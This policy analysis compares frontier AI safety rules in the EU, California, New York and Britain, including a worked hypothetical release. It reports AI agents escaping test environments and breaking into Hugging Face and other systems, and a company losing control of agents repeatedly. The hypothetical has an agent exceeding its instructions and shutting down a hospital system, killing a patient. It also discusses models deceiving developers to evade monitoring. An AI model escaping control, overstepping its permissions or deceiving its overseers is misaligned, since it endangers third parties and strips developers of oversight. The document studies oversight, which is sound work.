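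The EU AI Office formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the Commission will have grounds to evaluate the models itself. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had warned in September that the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

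The duty to report incidents has only partly worked. OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But it filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers disclosed that incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. If OpenAI is right, there may have been no serious breach to report. But the company made that judgement itself, and the Commission would have struggled to question it if the researchers had not come forward.

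Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026), so a developer could argue that it has no duty to report what an unreleased model does in its laboratory, however much damage follows. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

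The argument is weaker for a model that is already on sale when it misbehaves in a test. It is also awkward for companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, because they agreed to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. Meta made no such promise, and its Muse Spark model also broke into an outside system during testing.

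## What California and New York require of frontier developers

California and New York require much less of developers than the EU does. Each state requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them decide most of what the plan contains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later.

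Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then asked a group of experts for a new approach, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed.

### Who SB 53 covers

*California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's limit. The hypothetical cluster of ten thousand chips that would pass the EU's limit in 29 days would need about 289 days to pass California's. The count of operations includes any further training the developer does on an earlier model, so a company cannot stay below the limit by training in stages.

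Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The figure includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company counts as large. A start-up with few customers is exempt from these duties even if its model is very powerful.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

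- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyber-attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers may ignore the risk from information that people can easily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition of catastrophic risk gives companies less discretion than the Seoul commitments, which let each signatory decide which risks were severe, but it still excludes a great deal of harm, including an attack that could kill 40 people.

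### The framework and the reports

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets and checks thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents. It must also cover risks from internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

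The law sets no threshold itself and, unlike the EU Code, does not prohibit a company from going ahead while a risk is unacceptable.

A large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A company may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

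This settles the timing question that the Seoul commitments left open in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calling a public release "experimental" would probably not exempt it, because the law exempts only sharing a model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The public does not see these summaries.

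### Incidents, whistleblowers and false statements

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
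- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of these incidents can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and the company must not retaliate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

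*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. The new protections do not cover an engineer who discovers a danger but does not work in risk management. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report breaches of SB 53.

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

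### How New York's law differs

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it on 19 December, then signed an amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that copies much of California's SB 53, including its computation and revenue thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

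Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks that the two states require identical. New York does ask for the description "in detail", which might help the state to challenge a vague one. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
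| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-deployment summaries | Three months, or another period the developer sets | Three months, or another period the office accepts |
| Power to add reporting duties | No | Yes |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

Large developers must also file a statement with New York's office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so it is more like a company registration than a safety licence.

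The New York legislature's original text was considerably stronger. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule that neither state now has. It would also have let the state's attorney general read developers' safety protocols without redactions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's new office may restore some of the state's access by requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

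The original also covered companies based on how much they had spent on computation for training, with a threshold of $100 million, according to a PYMNTS summary. The switch to a revenue threshold favours companies that spend heavily before they earn much.

New York's amended RAISE Act does not require an annual independent audit, but sources disagree about whether the law originally signed did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an audit among the signed law's duties, while MultiState reports that legislators had cut the requirement before passage.

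### A promise that a state can enforce

Both laws legally require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework, misses a required report or makes a prohibited false statement. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Smaller developers do not face these penalties.

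The hypothetical developer set its threshold for biological weapons at a gain of 20 percentage points. If its framework rules out releasing a model above that threshold, and it releases one that scores 22 with safeguards on, it has broken the law in California. The same release would break only a promise under the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary.

However, the company still writes the plan and can rewrite it. SB 53's wording apparently lets it raise the threshold to 25, release the model and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this because a developer may change its framework if it publishes and justifies the new version.

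The laws also give company lawyers another reason to prefer vague commitments. The attorney general can test a commitment to a measurable threshold in court, but a developer that says it "may consider" a pause has promised almost nothing. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 already used such language.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards. Both arguments are reasonable for a first law, but they depend on the state learning enough from the reports to write a better law later.

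### No right to test a model

Neither law gives the state a right to test a model before or after release. Officials receive documents the developer has written. A developer must explain its approach to outside assessment, but it would break neither law by reporting that no outsider had assessed a particular model, unless its own framework had promised such an assessment. An attorney general who sued might obtain more evidence through the court, though probably long after the release.

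An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Auditors would have checked each company's conduct against its own protocols. The final text omits the audits.

### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

The public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported. Companies file reports through a confidential channel, described in the California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the state exempts these reports from its public records law. The office must start producing anonymised summaries in January 2027. Until then, most of the evidence comes from public disputes.

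In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. OpenAI disputed this, saying its safety report on the model had clarified ambiguous wording in the framework, according to Nolan (2026). The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law only required a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Even that low standard will be hard to enforce if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release.

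The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a larger gap. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

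Snow's reading follows from the definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only remaining criterion was deception of the developer. According to KQED, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might therefore not have applied. But an agent can escape unnoticed without deceiving anybody, and the state would also have had to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable in California, New York or Illinois, which has passed a similar law.

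New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would not have required developers to report near misses. New York defines an incident the same way California does, and that definition excludes them.

There is some evidence that a framework has affected a company's conduct. In August, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyber-attacks and that it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). This resembles what its framework requires while such a model is being developed. But OpenAI might well have paused without SB 53, because it had made much the same commitment in Seoul and had just suffered an embarrassing breakout.

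OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed, thinks the veto was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*).

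The resulting proposals, published on 18 November, would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, expand incident reporting, and let officials order a shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks: SB 813, on organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The November proposals are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

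### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state law by passing a statute. A president cannot repeal state law by order, so President Trump tried indirect pressure in an executive order of December 2025. IAPP reports that the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Despite the threat to New York's funding, which Government Technology also described, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order.

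The most detailed attempt in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires audits, so the draft would have been stricter on that point, but House Democrats rejected it within hours.

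EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its claim about the president is well supported, but a federal agency can sometimes override state law if it uses powers that Congress has given it.

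Congress had not replaced the state laws by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, but thought the new Congress might agree on a federal standard. Both California and New York can already let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, although New York would still require a copy of every report.

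## One model release under British, EU, Californian and New York rules

Suppose that a company in San Francisco, with annual revenue of $2 billion, releases a new model in Britain, the EU, California and New York on 15 March 2027. It has signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU Code, and some of its engineers work in New York. (The company, its dates and its results are invented.)

The company trains the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for all four sets of rules to apply. With a quarter of that computation, the model would fall under the EU's rules but outside both states' laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counted three models above the states' threshold in May 2026, and about fifteen between that threshold and the EU's. The count relies on outside estimates, so the true figures may well be higher.

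### Training

The company decides the size of the training run on 1 December 2026 and starts it the same day. It uses 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second. The run passes the EU's compute threshold after three days and California's after 29 days. It ends on 28 January.

The EU learns about the model first, through a notice the company must send the Commission by 15 December. The company must finish its safety framework within the next four weeks and send the AI Office a full copy five business days after that. California requires a published framework as soon as training starts, but the company does not have to tell the state that it is training a model.

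New York's law takes effect on 1 January, midway through the run. The company must register with the state's new AI office by then, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. The office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

British law requires nothing at this stage. The company promised in Seoul to assess risks during training "as appropriate" and to stop developing a model it cannot make safe. The reporting duty that Labour proposed in 2023 is not law, so ministers learn of the training run only if someone volunteers the information.

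### Internal deployment

From 28 January, the company's engineers use the model to write software and to help design its successor. In both states, the company must explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally", and it must follow that framework. It must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If it files at the end of each quarter, the states receive the first summary covering this model on 31 March, 16 days after the public release.

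Under the EU Code, the company must check the model's risks at points it chose in advance. Its report to the AI Office must also describe how the company uses the model internally, but the report is not due until release day.

The Seoul commitments may not cover internal use, and the company does not have to admit the independent experts whom Burnham has suggested placing inside AI companies. The company may therefore be the only body that knows what the model can do during the 46 days between the end of training and the release.

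### Testing

The EU Code is the only one of the four that requires outside testing, and it allows two exceptions. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release (METR, 2026). They may also need a version with minimal safeguards and access to the model's internal workings, if the company can provide these securely. Evaluators who start on 1 February would finish on 26 February, leaving the company a little over two weeks to fix what they find.

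California and New York require the company only to disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments.

Britain hopes the company will offer the model to AISI, but the company can refuse without breaking its Seoul commitments. If it agrees, AISI might also count as one of the independent evaluators under the EU Code, so one round of testing could serve both purposes. But the White House may ask companies to let American testers go first, as it did in September 2026.

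### Release

Suppose first that the tests put the model slightly above the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, even with safeguards. If the company's framework rules out release above that threshold, releasing the model would break the law in California and New York, as well as the company's Seoul promise, unless the company first raised the threshold. In the EU, the company would also have to persuade the AI Office that the new threshold was acceptable. British guidance from 2023 suggests only that the company tell the government about the result.

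Now suppose the model stays below the threshold. On 15 March the company publishes a report on its website for California and New York. Both states allow this report to be a section of its usual model card. The company also sends its Model Report, or a shorter interim version, to the AI Office. It does not have to send the British government a report, but people in Britain can read the one on its website.

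### A serious incident ten days later

On 25 March, an agent that a British medical supplier built on the model goes beyond its instructions. It enters a hospital's network and shuts down the system that matches blood for transfusions, and a patient dies. The model's developer learns of the model's role the same day.

A loss of control that causes a death is a critical safety incident in both California and New York, and neither state's definition is limited to deaths in the United States. The company must report to New York by 28 March and to California by 9 April. Under the EU Code, it must normally report a death to the AI Office within ten days, in this case by 4 April. The company might argue that an incident confined to Britain falls outside the EU AI Act because the Act concerns risks at EU level.

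If the agent is still active and more patients are in imminent danger, both states also require the company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such authorities include any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", which for a British hospital would most naturally mean a British one. This is the closest either law comes to requiring a direct warning to Britain.

The hospital may have to report the incident to its own regulator under British cyber-security rules, but the developer has no such duty. One of Burnham's guardrails is that developers report incidents quickly, so ministers would expect the developer to tell them. The new clause on AI agents would help ministers investigate only after they had made regulations under it.

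If the hospital cancelled operations for two days but nobody was hurt, the company would probably have nothing to report to California or New York, unless the model had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU duty is also uncertain because, as Bastians and Herbosch point out, the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cyber-security breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", but they are not binding.

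### The rules side by side

| Matter | Britain | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that made the Seoul commitments or agree to work with AISI | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
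| Safety framework | Promised, with publication | Required by the Code; full copy to the AI Office | Required, published and enforceable | As in California, but "in detail" |
| Thresholds | Set by the company | Set by the company; the AI Office can challenge them | Set by the company | Set by the company |
| Outside testing | Optional | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose its extent | As in California |
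| Government access before release | Only if the company agrees | No routine access; the Commission can demand a model in some circumstances | No right | No right |
| Internal deployment | Unclear | Covered by the Code | Covered by the framework, with confidential summaries | As in California |
| Incident reports | No duty on developers as such | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
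| Whistleblowers | General employment law | EU whistleblowing law; the Code also bars retaliation | Special protection for risk staff; general law for others | No new protection |
| Power to stop a release | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None in SB 53 | None, though developers must register |
| Consequence of refusal | Bad publicity and strained relations | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

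For this company, the largest EU fine would be about $60 million, while a first violation in California or New York would cost at most $1 million, or 0.05 per cent of its annual revenue.

Published comparisons differ on some of these entries. METR's summary table lists the same whistleblower protections for New York as for California, while CSIS finds none in New York's law. CSIS is right, because the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers. But CSIS gives SB 53's start date as January 2027, which is a year too late. It also concludes that companies have longer to report incidents in the EU than under most American bills, although it reports that several of those bills allow 15 days, the longest period in the EU Code.

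Sources also disagree about what companies must publish in the EU. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports. METR says this applies only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. METR's account matches the Code, so the company may have to publish less in Europe than in California.

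### One framework for four places

The four sets of rules agree most closely on the safety framework. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, including the Seoul commitments, and found four measures in all of them: a framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk reduction.

The company can therefore write one framework for all four places. It could start with the detail New York requires and add what only the EU Code requires, such as coverage of harmful manipulation and an estimate of when its models will reach the next level of risk. It would meet the remaining Seoul promise by explaining how governments and other outsiders help assess its models. METR (2025) has published a free template with sections on risk tiers, outside evaluators and model reports. The company can also build on existing industry practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s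 GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' public documents with a draft of the Code, and CSIS says the comparison shows a great deal of alignment.

The company's lawyers may still prefer two documents: a brief public framework for the states and a fuller one given to the AI Office in confidence. Every promise in the published framework becomes enforceable in California and New York, so breaking a detailed commitment written for the EU could lead to a fine in either state. New York requires enough detail to limit how brief the public version can be, but British readers would still learn less because they would see only that version.

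The agreement is also weaker evidence for this approach than it looks. CSIS attributes it to the same small group of companies, academics and campaigners advising on many of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed bill and then helped to lead work on the EU Code. IAPP, however, argues that SB 53 and the EU's Act have nothing in common beyond both being governance frameworks. IAPP has the better case on penalties and the power to examine a model.

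### British testers and American disclosure

Britain has experienced state testers, but they have no legal right to access a model. California and New York can penalise a developer for a misleading report but cannot demand access to the model to check the report. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

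California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has other powers, but they have not made information easy to get. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The court has not yet decided the case.

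AISI's testers could help fill this gap. If they found that a model was much more dangerous than its published report suggested, their results might help California show that the company had made a misleading statement. But AISI would have good reason not to share those results, because if it passed them to a prosecutor, the company might not give it another model.

### How far foreign law protects British users

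Britain gets much of the protection that other governments require without passing a law of its own. If the company sells the same model everywhere, the safeguards it adds to satisfy the EU's AI Office also protect British users, as does the security that keeps criminals from stealing the weights. British journalists and hospitals can read the reports published for California and New York. From 2028 they should also be able to read redacted audit reports because, according to METR, Illinois will require large developers to commission an independent audit every year and publish a version of it.

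British users can report a critical safety incident to California or New York, because both laws provide a channel for "a member of the public" and do not require that person to live in the state. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

This protection depends on the company treating Britain like its larger markets. It could apply stricter filters in the EU but not in Britain, though running two versions costs money. If the Commission ordered it to withdraw the model from the EU, the company could still sell it in Britain.

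The company could also choose not to release the model in the EU. The model would then need no outside evaluation under the Code, and the AI Office would receive no report. This is realistic, since the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delay or withhold models more often in the EU than in Britain. The California and New York laws would still cover this company, but they would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and they would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no American business.

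Releasing the model in Britain first would have a smaller effect. If British customers got it on 15 February and Europeans a month later, the AI Office might receive its report four weeks after British users got access. The Californian report would probably still be due on 15 February, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, with no mention of where that party must be.

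Confidentiality is the larger problem for the British government. After the death at the hospital, the company's reports to California and New York would be exempt from both states' public records laws. The first official summaries to cover the incident would be due in January 2028, more than nine months later, and would not name the company. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI's agents had also attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. A government in that position may have to rely on the company, or on a court case in another country, to learn what happened.

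Britain might be able to obtain incident reports from New York. California may pass them to its legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the list omits foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which the law does not define. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, by Keshav Narayan (2026; not the British minister), proposes that American states exchange such reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. AISI could ask New York for a similar arrangement, but the office could refuse, and a court might decide that "other governmental entities" covers only American bodies.

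An engineer in San Francisco could not safely warn AISI either, because SB 53's special protection for risk staff does not cover reports to foreign governments.

Other legislatures can also change these protections without consulting Britain. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. British users might gain if the US government kept a dangerous model off every market, but they could lose the public reports that California and New York now require unless Congress required similar ones.

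## The arguments for and against a British statute

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for a British law on frontier AI in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. Eighteen days after publication, Jonathan Reynolds, who runs the department the committee scrutinises, rejected a legal duty to submit models for testing.

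The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry began on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

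### What the committee wants

The committee's case for safety rules is partly economic. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that this depends on people trusting the technology. It said that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests had damaged that trust. This is plausible, but the £400 billion figure doesn't show how much of the gain would be lost without a safety law.

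The committee found ten gaps in British oversight. Before a model's release, Britain has no definition of the harms and risks it will accept, no legal power to obtain the model, no independent check on the developer's safety claims, and no requirement for evidence that the model is safe. Controls on training, containment and internal deployment are also insufficient. After release, developers have no duty to report incidents, and ministers have no power to restrict or halt deployment. The other three gaps are weak safeguards for irreversible releases, poor routes to compensation, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

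The committee made recommendations on all ten, and several would be hard to turn into law. For example, a legal right of access would have to specify which version of a model testers receive, or a company could give them the public version with its filters on. Routine access before release would also go further than EU law, under which the Commission can demand access to a model only in some circumstances.

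A duty to show evidence of safety before release would shift the burden of proof from AISI, which now has to find a danger and persuade the company that it matters, to the company, which would have to justify the release. Metreweli, the MI6 chief, wants independent testing before release and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). But a drug company tests a product for particular uses, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. AISI has also told Burnham that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, so a law that demanded proof of safety might block every release. Requiring strong evidence about a short list of severe harms would be more realistic.

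Metreweli wanted models tested early because "released models cannot be recalled", according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). This is true of open-weight models, but a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Incident reporting would probably be the easiest recommendation to enact, because the largest developers already have to report some incidents to the EU and California. Britain could require a copy of each report, but it would need a broader definition of an incident than California's, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and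 ARIA governance*, 2026).

A power to halt deployment could be a power to order that a model no longer be offered in Britain, or that the computers running it be switched off. In September, peers called for emergency powers to do the second. Such powers could stop an agent that was attacking hospitals from a British data centre, but not one running in Virginia. Shutting down a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that depend on it.

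The committee thought that no single law could deal with every risk and proposed five approaches:

- targeted laws and regulations on known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

A targeted rule or a general duty would affect developers most directly. A targeted rule, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, is clear but covers only the dangers Parliament has thought of. A general duty can cover new dangers, but a company may not know whether it has complied until a court decides. British employers have had such a duty since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires them to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". They can interpret it using decades of guidance and court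 decisions, but AI developers would not have this help at first.

### The human rights committee's broader bill

Two months earlier, a committee of MPs and peers had, for different reasons, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes prison software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, workers flagged for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition used in public places without consent. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate other uses according to their risk, with strong sanctions.

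The human rights committee's central argument concerns who should be responsible for preventing harm. The committee found that companies that build AI systems have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use them, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a risk. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations include due-diligence duties on developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the proposed regulator would oversee the whole AI supply chain.

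This conflicts with the government's policy. In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The human rights committee's evidence gives good reason to doubt that this approach works for the people affected, but much of that evidence concerns systems far less capable than frontier models. A bill covering both subjects would affect thousands of organisations and could stall, as Kyle's did after he added copyright. The two committees' proposals would be easier to pass as separate bills.

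### Whether voluntary access is enough

Supporters of a statute argue that a company can withdraw AISI's access at any time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and the company disagree about a model's safety.

AISI has tested more than 30 models without any legal power, which shows that companies often cooperate. They may not cooperate when testing matters most, because a company that expects an alarming or embarrassing result has the strongest reason to withhold its model, and AISI cannot compel it to provide access.

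Opponents can reply that a British law might not have helped in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back. But that was an informal request, not an export ban, and a legal duty to submit models in Britain would have given the companies a reason to refuse it or ask for an exception. Without that duty, a company can comply with such a request without breaking British law.

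Even with a right of access, AISI could only object if it found a severe danger and the company released the model anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, therefore wants a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

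### Whether legal powers would cost AISI the companies' trust

Opponents also argue that compulsion would turn AISI from a trusted partner into an inspector, and that companies would then share only what the law required. Companies now give AISI a great deal of help voluntarily. They have switched off hacking filters for its tests, and Anthropic published its own analysis alongside AISI's after the July incident. Parliament would struggle to write a legal duty that secured the same help from a company's engineers.

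Some evidence suggests that companies share less under compulsion. California's attorney general, for example, alleges that OpenAI disclosed little in response to his subpoenas. But he was investigating the company's past conduct, which gave its lawyers good reason to be cautious. A routine safety test is less threatening, and it helps the developer find flaws before criminals do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU Code before the Commission could fine them, so the prospect of penalties did not stop them from agreeing to share information.

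The effect on trust would depend on who held the powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed making AISI itself the regulator. The same people would then help companies find flaws and decide whether to punish those companies, which seems likely to make companies more guarded. The Commons committee emphasised that AISI is not a regulator and wanted to protect and strengthen its voluntary cooperation, which fits better with giving the powers to a separate regulator. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch similarly investigates crashes without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines.

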